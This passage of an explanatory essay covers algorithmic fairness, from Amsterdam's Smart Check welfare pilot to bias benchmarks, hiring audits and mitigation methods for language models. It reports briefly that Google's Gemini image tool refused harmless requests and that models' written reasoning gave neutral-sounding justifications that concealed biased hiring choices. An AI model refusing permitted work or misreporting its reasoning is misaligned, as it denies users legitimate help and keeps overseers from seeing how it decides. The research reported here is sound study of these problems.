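Caseworkers then went back to selecting applications themselves. The city's tests had shown that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that did worse in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that by ending the project, the city also chose to return to a biased process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold software to a higher standard when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. The city has promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

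This is a good argument for comparing the model with the caseworkers and correcting both. But it doesn't justify using this model, because by Lighthouse's figures the pilot led to more investigations without finding errors at a higher rate.

Some critics wouldn't have accepted a more accurate model either. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates, called for an end to the project. It thought using so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed some of the model's features, including age, but continued the project. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, agrees that the existing process was also discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to address benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and its own distrust of recipients.

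Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned before the pilot that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall but still leave migrant women at a disadvantage. In his view, past data can't justify suspicion of a particular person, so the city had applied every recommended safeguard to "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Taken strictly, this objection also applies to a caseworker who relies on experience. His other objection, that the city hadn't shown the model was necessary, is stronger. Meuwese and colleagues found that Amsterdam had been more careful than Rotterdam, which used a similar model, but hadn't explained why it needed machine learning or why it hadn't considered simpler rules.

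De Zwart suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Such a model could still overlook some groups more than others. But a false positive would mean telling someone about a benefit they can't get, which does far less harm than an unjustified investigation.

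## Do fairness tests cause similar harms in language models?

Amsterdam's model either flagged an application or didn't, so the city could count the model's errors in each group. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text instead. If someone asks it for career advice, its answer isn't a yes-or-no decision that can be used to calculate a selection rate. It's also less clear who is affected, since the text may influence the user, the people it describes or later readers.

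Developers therefore test language models with bias benchmarks, standard sets of questions for comparing models. The widely used Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) describes two people and asks, for example, which of them couldn't follow a discussion. If the description doesn't provide the answer, the correct response is "not enough info". In paired-prompt tests, the tester sends the same request twice, changing only a name or a group, and compares the answers. Most of these tests count any difference between groups as bias, even when the correct answer depends on the group.

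### When identical treatment is the wrong answer

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 favoured models that ignore group differences. Yet US law sometimes treats groups differently. For example, the military draft has applied to men but not women, and employers must reasonably accommodate religious dress. The paper calls a model's ability to recognise such distinctions "difference awareness".

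They then built eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half. One legal question describes a clothing store that forbids employees to wear anything on their heads. The store may refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap, but it has to accommodate a hijab. A model that treats everyone the same by answering "neither headpiece requires accommodation" gets the law wrong.

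Each benchmark gives two scores:

Difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

Contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where the groups should be treated alike)

Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 400 of the 1,000 questions that call for it, and wrongly does so in 100 of the 1,000 that don't. It scores 0.4 for difference awareness (400/1,000) and 0.8 for contextual awareness (400/500). A model that never distinguishes between groups scores zero for difference awareness, but could get a perfect score on a test that rewards identical treatment.

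Between September and December 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two older benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

The team also tried four common debiasing prompts, such as a request to give an unbiased answer, on three of the larger models. The prompts lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

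Part of this damage depends on the values behind the questions. Four of the benchmarks test facts and the other four test judgements, such as whether more effort should go into recruiting Black Americans as management analysts. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark that question differently. The debiasing prompts had far larger effects on the judgement questions, so the most reliable evidence of harm is the smaller decline on the factual ones. The benchmarks also have no questions about medical reasons for treating groups differently, which is a serious gap because *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* describes growing use of these models in triage and clinical decision support.

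Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognise the differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They tested ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6-Luna, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, on the four judgement benchmarks. Their method has the model decide whether the situation calls for a distinction before answering the question. In 38 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, this gave higher difference awareness than asking directly, asking the model to remove bias from its answer, or supplying definitions of the two principles. This is good evidence that results from a single prompt can understate what a model can do. But a model can also raise this score by distinguishing more often, even when it shouldn't, so a developer would need to check contextual awareness as well.

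### Google's image generator

Google made a similar mistake with pictures. In early February 2024, it added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. Users soon shared historically false images it had made, such as pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Gizmodo (2024) also reported that the tool appeared to refuse to show white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke".

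Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people. The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained what had gone wrong in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because a user anywhere in the world who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan said Google hadn't wanted it to refuse to depict any group.

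Google's account doesn't mention a fairness metric, so the episode is evidence about a careless correction rather than a misleading test. But the false images would have passed a test that only counted how often each group appeared. Without any tuning, requests that didn't specify ethnicity might again have produced mostly one kind of person, which is the problem the tuning was meant to solve.

### Passing direct tests and failing indirect ones

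A model can also pass a fairness test because the test's questions are too direct. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions and treated groups almost alike in 70 yes-or-no decisions.

Bai and colleagues then adapted a psychological test of implicit bias, the associations people show indirectly even when they say they hold egalitarian views. They gave a model a list of words and two names, such as Julia and Ben, and told it to write one of the names after each word. The score is the share of stereotypically female words that went to Julia, plus the share of stereotypically male words that went to Ben, minus 1. If Julia gets three of seven wedding words and Ben gets six of seven office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. A score of 0 means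 no bias, and 1 means that every word followed the stereotype.

Researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, in spring 2024 and found associations matching 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared a base model with a version that had gone through alignment, the further training that developers use to prevent harmful answers. Alignment reduced the model's explicit bias, but the share of negative words that it linked to "black" rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral. These results may partly reflect the use of "black" and "white" for colours. When the prompts used racial names, the aligned model's figure was only 38.5%.

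Sun and colleagues conclude that the aligned model didn't represent race when the wording was ambiguous, so its safeguards didn't activate. Making it represent race more strongly reduced the bias. This is the clearest sign in these studies that fairness training can backfire by making a model fail to represent a group. It's less clear that this harms anyone, because a model that links the colour black with "horrible" may not treat Black people worse.

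### Do the associations predict harmful decisions?

Bai and colleagues tested this with a second set of prompts. In one, the model writes profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggests which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. Across their scenarios, a one-point rise in GPT-4's association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory choice by about 2.68. If the probability of a discriminatory choice was 50%, that would raise it to 73%.

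However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its answers to the first could have influenced its answers to the second. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that the decisions mirrored the word lists, which makes them less realistic. When they asked about one person at a time, GPT-4 showed less bias.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, found no link between bias on short tests and bias in realistic use. They gave seven models three short tests of gender stereotypes about jobs. One measured whether a male or female word was more likely to follow a phrase such as "accountant is". They then had the models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for English learners. The model with the least bias on the short tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen one to have the least bias in the longer texts. Results from the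 three kinds of longer text also mostly disagreed with one another.

The two findings are compatible, because Bai and colleagues matched each decision to its word test, while Lum and colleagues compared different tasks. Seven models are also too few to rule out a weak relationship. Developers can therefore use an indirect test to decide where to look, as Bai and colleagues recommend, but a low score is poor evidence that a model will treat job applicants fairly. Developers also should not simply push the score to zero, because, as Bai and colleagues point out, a model without these associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

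Scores can also fall without any change in the model's training. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on models released by 2025, with and without reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
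| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Apsel and Jones caution that the models with lower scores may be less biased or may just do better on this test.

### Newer models in hiring

Hiring gives testers a decision they can count. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 whether to invite applicants to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in a typically Black or white name. The table gives the invitation rate for white names minus the rate for Black names:

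| Model | Released | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

For comparison, an experiment with applications to 108 large US companies found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white names. Of the 13 models released after GPT-3.5-turbo, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, though GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender.

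Gao and colleagues think that developers' alignment training first reversed the bias and then, as the training improved, moved some models towards neutrality. The pattern fits this explanation, but they didn't compare the same model before and after such training, and they had only one model from 2023. If they are right, the early corrections replaced a disadvantage for Black applicants with a usually smaller one for white applicants.

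A language model that shows little bias in a simple test may show more in realistic use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) instructed models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to discriminate. The models showed little bias when given plain CVs. When the researchers added details such as a company's name and culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning contained neutral-sounding justifications that didn't reveal the bias.

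The experiment shows that an employer could test a model with plain CVs, approve it and then use it in a setting where it discriminates. It doesn't show that the anti-bias instructions caused the gaps, because every prompt contained one. Asking the model to explain itself isn't a dependable remedy either. In a test of 18 models, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that requests for a rationale tended to increase bias, though the effects varied by model.

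Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the models' internal signals for race and gender, which kept the gaps below 2.5 points. That suits hiring, where a name shouldn't matter. The same edit could cause harm in a model that gives legal or medical advice, because the model might then miss distinctions it should make.

### Training can widen the gap or close it downwards

Developers commonly improve a language model by having it write several responses to a prompt, scoring them with a second program called a reward model, and making high-scoring responses more likely. The training compares responses only with others to the same prompt, so it doesn't detect when a woman gets worse advice than a man who asks the same question. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that this standard training improved responses overall but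 widened differences in quality between groups. Their reward model also gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person.

Multiple-choice tests can't detect such differences in free text, and comparing texts word by word would penalise harmless changes such as a different pronoun. Demir and colleagues compare quality instead. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. Where it shouldn't, one version of their method adds a penalty based on the average scores of the two sets of responses, μ and μ′:

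penalty = ½(μ − μ′)²

If one group's responses average 8 and the other's 6, the penalty is 2. The penalty is zero whenever the averages match, whether both are 8, 6 or 3. On its own, it therefore permits levelling down, and each training step pushes the higher average down as well as the lower one up. Demir and colleagues also keep the ordinary reward for good responses, which discourages a general decline. They report that their methods reduced the differences, preserved overall quality and still let the models adapt their answers when race or gender was relevant.

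Overall quality could stay the same even if one group's responses got better and the other's got worse, so a developer should also check each group's quality before and after training. Measuring only the gap between groups isn't enough, because a model with a smaller gap can be less accurate. On a task using cases from the European Court of Human Rights, *HALF* (2025) found no gap between male and female applicants with GPT-4.1-mini, but the model was less accurate overall than others with small gaps.

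## What makes these harms less likely?

Skipping fairness measurement avoids misleading metrics but does not prevent discrimination. Lighthouse Reports investigated welfare-fraud algorithms in five European countries and found evidence that they discriminated against vulnerable groups, often with severe consequences. Rotterdam told the reporters that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

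Amsterdam's own tests revealed bias in Smart Check before its flags had consequences for anyone, and the pilot then gave the city reasons to stop. This comparison can't isolate the effect of testing, because Amsterdam was careful in other ways too. But an untested model can discriminate as much as a tested one, and the organisation using it has no figures to prompt it to look for the cause.

Measuring by itself changes nobody's loan or benefit. The risks come from what people do next, when they apply a correction or publish a reassuring result, and most proposed safeguards apply at that point. Few have evidence from real decisions:

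| Safeguard | Harm it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Report every group's rates | Levelling down | Benchmarks, and an outside audit in Amsterdam |
| Correct only the disadvantaged group's decisions | Losses for the other group | Benchmarks only |
| Set minimum levels, or improve the worst-off group's results | Levelling down, neglect of one group | Benchmarks only |
| Choose the metric and groups in advance | Picking a result that passes | None |
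| Report results under all reasonable choices | Picking a result that passes | One census dataset |
| Improve the label or data first | Copying errors in the records | Real health records, without following patients |
| Show users the trade-offs | Careless choice of model | One study of 54 students |
| Involve the people affected | Ignoring what matters to them | 18 people in an imagined credit case |
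| Run a pilot and be ready to stop | Failures that appear only in use | In use, in Amsterdam |

Such evidence is hard to collect. Deng and colleagues found that only three of 161 studies of industry practice used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work.

### Report every group's rates

A table of each group's rates before and after a correction shows whether the correction helped one group or merely hurt the other. In *OxonFair*, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) present a toolkit with a separate function for such tables and recommend that data scientists focus on it. Producing the table takes little extra work, since any toolkit has to calculate these rates to measure the gap between groups.

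An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how a gap can mislead someone who is choosing between corrections. They used MirrorFair, a method that trains one model on the real data and another on a counterfactual version, then combines their predictions. They applied it either to everyone or only to the unprivileged group, leaving the other group's original decisions alone. The table shows how the one-group version compared in 32 tasks:

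| | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged group's selection rate | 19 | 12 | 1 |
| Unprivileged group's selection rate | 1 | 31 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 2 | 28 | 2 |
| Precision | 0 | 26 | 6 |
| Gap in selection rates | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 2 | 23 | 7 |

The unprivileged group did equally well under both versions, and the privileged group usually did better under the one-group version. But the one-group version had a wider gap in selection rates in half the tasks. A developer who saw only the gaps would have chosen to take favourable decisions away from the privileged group without giving any more to the unprivileged group.

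Outsiders can use group-level figures too. Lighthouse asked Amsterdam for counts of correct and incorrect decisions, broken down by eight characteristics, for three sets of records, before and after the correction. These counts revealed the harm to parents. Lighthouse thinks other public bodies could also run outsiders' tests on records they can't share, although its own investigation took eight months and it had to trust the city's figures.

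### Correct only the disadvantaged group's decisions

The one-group version of MirrorFair helps some people by giving out more favourable decisions, but this can still cause harm. On average, it raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the ordinary version. With 10,000 applicants, that means about 330 extra loans instead of 230. A bank with a fixed lending budget would have to refuse someone else, and some of the extra borrowers might default.

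The method also treats people differently because of their race or sex. A woman and a man with identical records could get different answers because the correction applies only to her. Chen and colleagues don't discuss whether this is lawful. In the United States, many lenders and employers probably couldn't use the method because of the rules described earlier, which prohibit using race or sex in credit decisions and separate cut-offs in hiring tests.

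Delaney and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own toolkit, which sets a separate cut-off for each group. They call this "a form of positive discrimination" and say it may be legally or ethically inappropriate in many situations. They also note that other fairness methods may do the same thing, so a developer can't avoid the objection just by choosing a method without explicit group cut-offs.

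The man in the example is no worse off than he was under the uncorrected model, but he can still object that he would have got the loan if he were a woman. The bank's best answer depends on why the groups' results differ. If the model underestimates how reliably women repay, a woman is more likely to repay than a man with the same score, and the correction removes that error. If the scores are calibrated for both groups, the bank would instead have to argue that existing inequality justifies the different treatment, which many people and some laws reject.

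### Set a minimum, or improve the worst result

The hospital in the earlier example could require its cancer test to detect at least 90% of cases in every group, instead of requiring equal rates. It would then have to improve detection for the worse-served group and would have no reason to worsen it for the other.

Delaney and colleagues tested such minimums on CelebA, the collection of face photographs described earlier, with 26 features to recognise and sex as the protected attribute. They compared moving one cut-off for everyone with using separate cut-offs for men and women:

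| Minimum true positive rate in each group | Accuracy with one adjustment for everyone | Accuracy with separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| 75% | 84.5% | 87.3% |
| 90% | 77.6% | 81.8% |

Separate cut-offs reduced the drawbacks of a high minimum but didn't remove them. If no cut-offs meet the minimum, the software returns the closest ones it can find, so the user has to check the result. The search also becomes much slower with more groups. In a related test on a laptop, it took 0.8 seconds for four groups and 43 seconds for five, so it is impractical for many combinations of race, sex and age.

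A fairness constraint is more dependable if the software enforces it on records that the model wasn't trained on. In one test on the Adult dataset, Fairlearn's method produced no gap in true positive rates on the training records but an 8.8-point gap on new ones. OxonFair, which set its cut-offs on separate records, left a gap of 1.1 points with the same accuracy.

Someone still has to decide which rate needs a minimum. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that a minimum could apply to selection rates as easily as to true positive rates. The choice matters because a hospital could meet any minimum for detecting cancer by referring every patient, so it also needs a limit on false alarms.

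The minimax approach doesn't require anyone to pick a minimum. It looks for the model whose highest error rate in any group is as low as possible. Suppose a developer has three models:

| | Group A's error rate | Group B's error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Model 2 | 15% | 22% | 22% |
| Model 3 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Minimax chooses Model 2. A developer who insisted on equal error rates would choose Model 3, which is worse for both groups.

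Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, give an algorithm for finding such a model. It trains a model, gives more weight to the groups with higher errors, and repeats this over many rounds. The final system picks one of these models at random for each decision. They tried this on COMPAS data, protecting groups defined by race and by sex at the same time. The highest error rate for any group was about 32.5%, whereas a method that equalised the errors gave every group an error rate of 38% to 39%. Equalising the errors therefore made every group worse off, though they measured the errors on the same records they had used for training.

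Minimax works badly when one group is much harder to predict than another. Suppose no model can get group B's error rate below 30%. One model has error rates of 5% for group A and 30.5% for group B, while another has 29% and 30%. Minimax selects the second, which raises group A's error rate by 24 points to lower group B's by half a point. Diana and colleagues propose letting the user set a slightly higher limit on each group's error rate, say 31%. The software then looks for the model with the lowest overall error within that limit, which here would be the first model.

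A related approach compares each group's result with the best it could get from its own model, and tries to keep the largest shortfall small. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, show that this can fail too. They predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age alone. Compared with guessing the average income for everyone, the best possible model could reduce errors about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the largest shortfall gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but made predictions for white workers worse than guessing the average.

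Han and colleagues propose measuring what share of its possible improvement each group gets, then making the smallest share as large as possible. In this example, both groups got 57%. They proved that their method leaves no group worse off than it would be under the simple guess. But a developer has to estimate the best possible result for each group, which is difficult when a group is small.

Minimax also works poorly with small groups, because a few bad records can dominate the result. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (2023) shows that someone who can corrupt about as many records as a small group contains can always raise that group's error rate, which makes the minimax objective ineffective.

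### Choose the test before seeing the results

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) measured how much freedom an evaluator has even without changing the metric. They used US census data to predict who has public health insurance, and combined nine design choices to produce 61,440 models. They then evaluated each model in 28 ways, varying whether they compared white people with everyone else or treated each racial group separately, whether they dropped certain groups, and whether they used all the test data or only a part, such as Los Angeles.

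Each model's score was Fairlearn's single figure for equalized odds, which ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst scores across evaluations differed by at least 0.9. One model scored 0.638 in the standard evaluation but 0 in another.

Very small groups probably explain part of this spread. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data. If only one member of a group has insurance, the group's true positive rate must be 0% or 100%. Some of the choices were also bad, and Simson and colleagues strongly discourage dropping groups. A larger and more balanced dataset might give less room for manipulation, but an evaluator could still look for a favourable result.

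They recommend reporting the results of all the choices. For evaluation choices, this takes little compute because the model stays the same. Testing every combination of design choices means training thousands of models, but a random 1% of the combinations was enough to identify the choices that mattered most.

A long list of results can still hide the one that matters. An employer could commit in advance to testing each job separately, at the cut-off it will use, and report the other results alongside. That would also stop it relying on a pooled audit that hides a gap in one job. It should still be free to report unexpected problems. Simson and colleagues didn't test whether organisations keep such commitments.

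### Repair the data before correcting the model

If the label is wrong, developers can't rely on any of these constraints to help the right people. Delaney and colleagues warn against using a fairness toolkit as a "sticking plaster" and say developers should first correct errors in how they collected the data.

The best evidence for this order comes from the healthcare algorithm described earlier, where a better label removed most of the bias without any mitigation method. That test used real patients' records, so it is much closer to practice than most benchmark studies, but it didn't measure whether more patients got help.

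Missing data can also limit a correction. When Delaney and colleagues tried their toolkit on hate speech and toxic comments, it had to infer gender or religion from short texts. Supplying the true groups didn't reliably improve the results, which suggested that the main problem was too few examples of hateful or toxic text.

Collecting better data takes time and money. A hospital may have to order tests, and a city may have to investigate a random sample of applications that nobody found suspicious. A company that bought its model would have to persuade the vendor to collect better data.

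### Show users what they are giving up

The toolkit fairkit-learn trains and evaluates thousands of models and shows the user a small selection. It leaves out a model if another is at least as good on every chosen measure and better on at least one. The user can then see how much each improvement in fairness would reduce accuracy.

Fairkit-learn's developers compared it with AI Fairness 360 and scikit-learn, a general machine learning library with no fairness metrics, in a study of 54 students. The students found models with a better balance of fairness and accuracy when they used fairkit-learn. Users could choose models up to 67% fairer and 10% more accurate than those they were likely to train with scikit-learn.

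Those are best-case figures, and scikit-learn is a weak comparison because it doesn't help users look for fairness. The students also had a tutorial for each tool and no manager, deadline or applicants to worry about. "Fairer" here means a better score on a metric, so the study can't show that anyone affected by the models would be better off. Searching thousands of models makes it more likely that the best-scoring model did well by luck, so the user should test it on new data.

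### Ask the people affected, and be ready to stop

People affected by a decision may care about things a standard audit leaves out. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people without AI training to define fairness for a model that rates borrowers. The participants produced 47 criteria in sessions of about 95 minutes, using an interactive tool with a researcher's help.

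Only 15 of these criteria used a single existing metric, and two of the 15 concerned a protected attribute. One participant wanted unskilled workers who were good borrowers to have the same chance of approval as others. Another wanted to protect people over 65 as well as those under 25, the group that credit models usually consider. The most common kind of criterion, with 18 examples, concerned which information the model should use and how much weight to give it.

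An organisation can't simply turn these wishes into rules. Ten of the criteria required leaving certain information out of training, but earlier examples show that this may not remove the information's influence. The participants had a good reason to object to its use, but the developer still has to find a method that does what they want. Luo and colleagues studied only credit, with a small sample recruited through a university, and nobody has tested whether a model built to such criteria treats borrowers better.

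Consultation also needs to carry some power over the decision. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to Smart Check, but that didn't stop the project. It ended because an official was able and willing to act on the evidence from the pilot.

Other organisations could decide before launch who has that authority and which results would make them stop. They should also calculate how many cases a pilot needs to give a clear answer. Before the pilot, they can test the model on decisions that have no consequences, as Amsterdam did, and measure the existing process in the same way.
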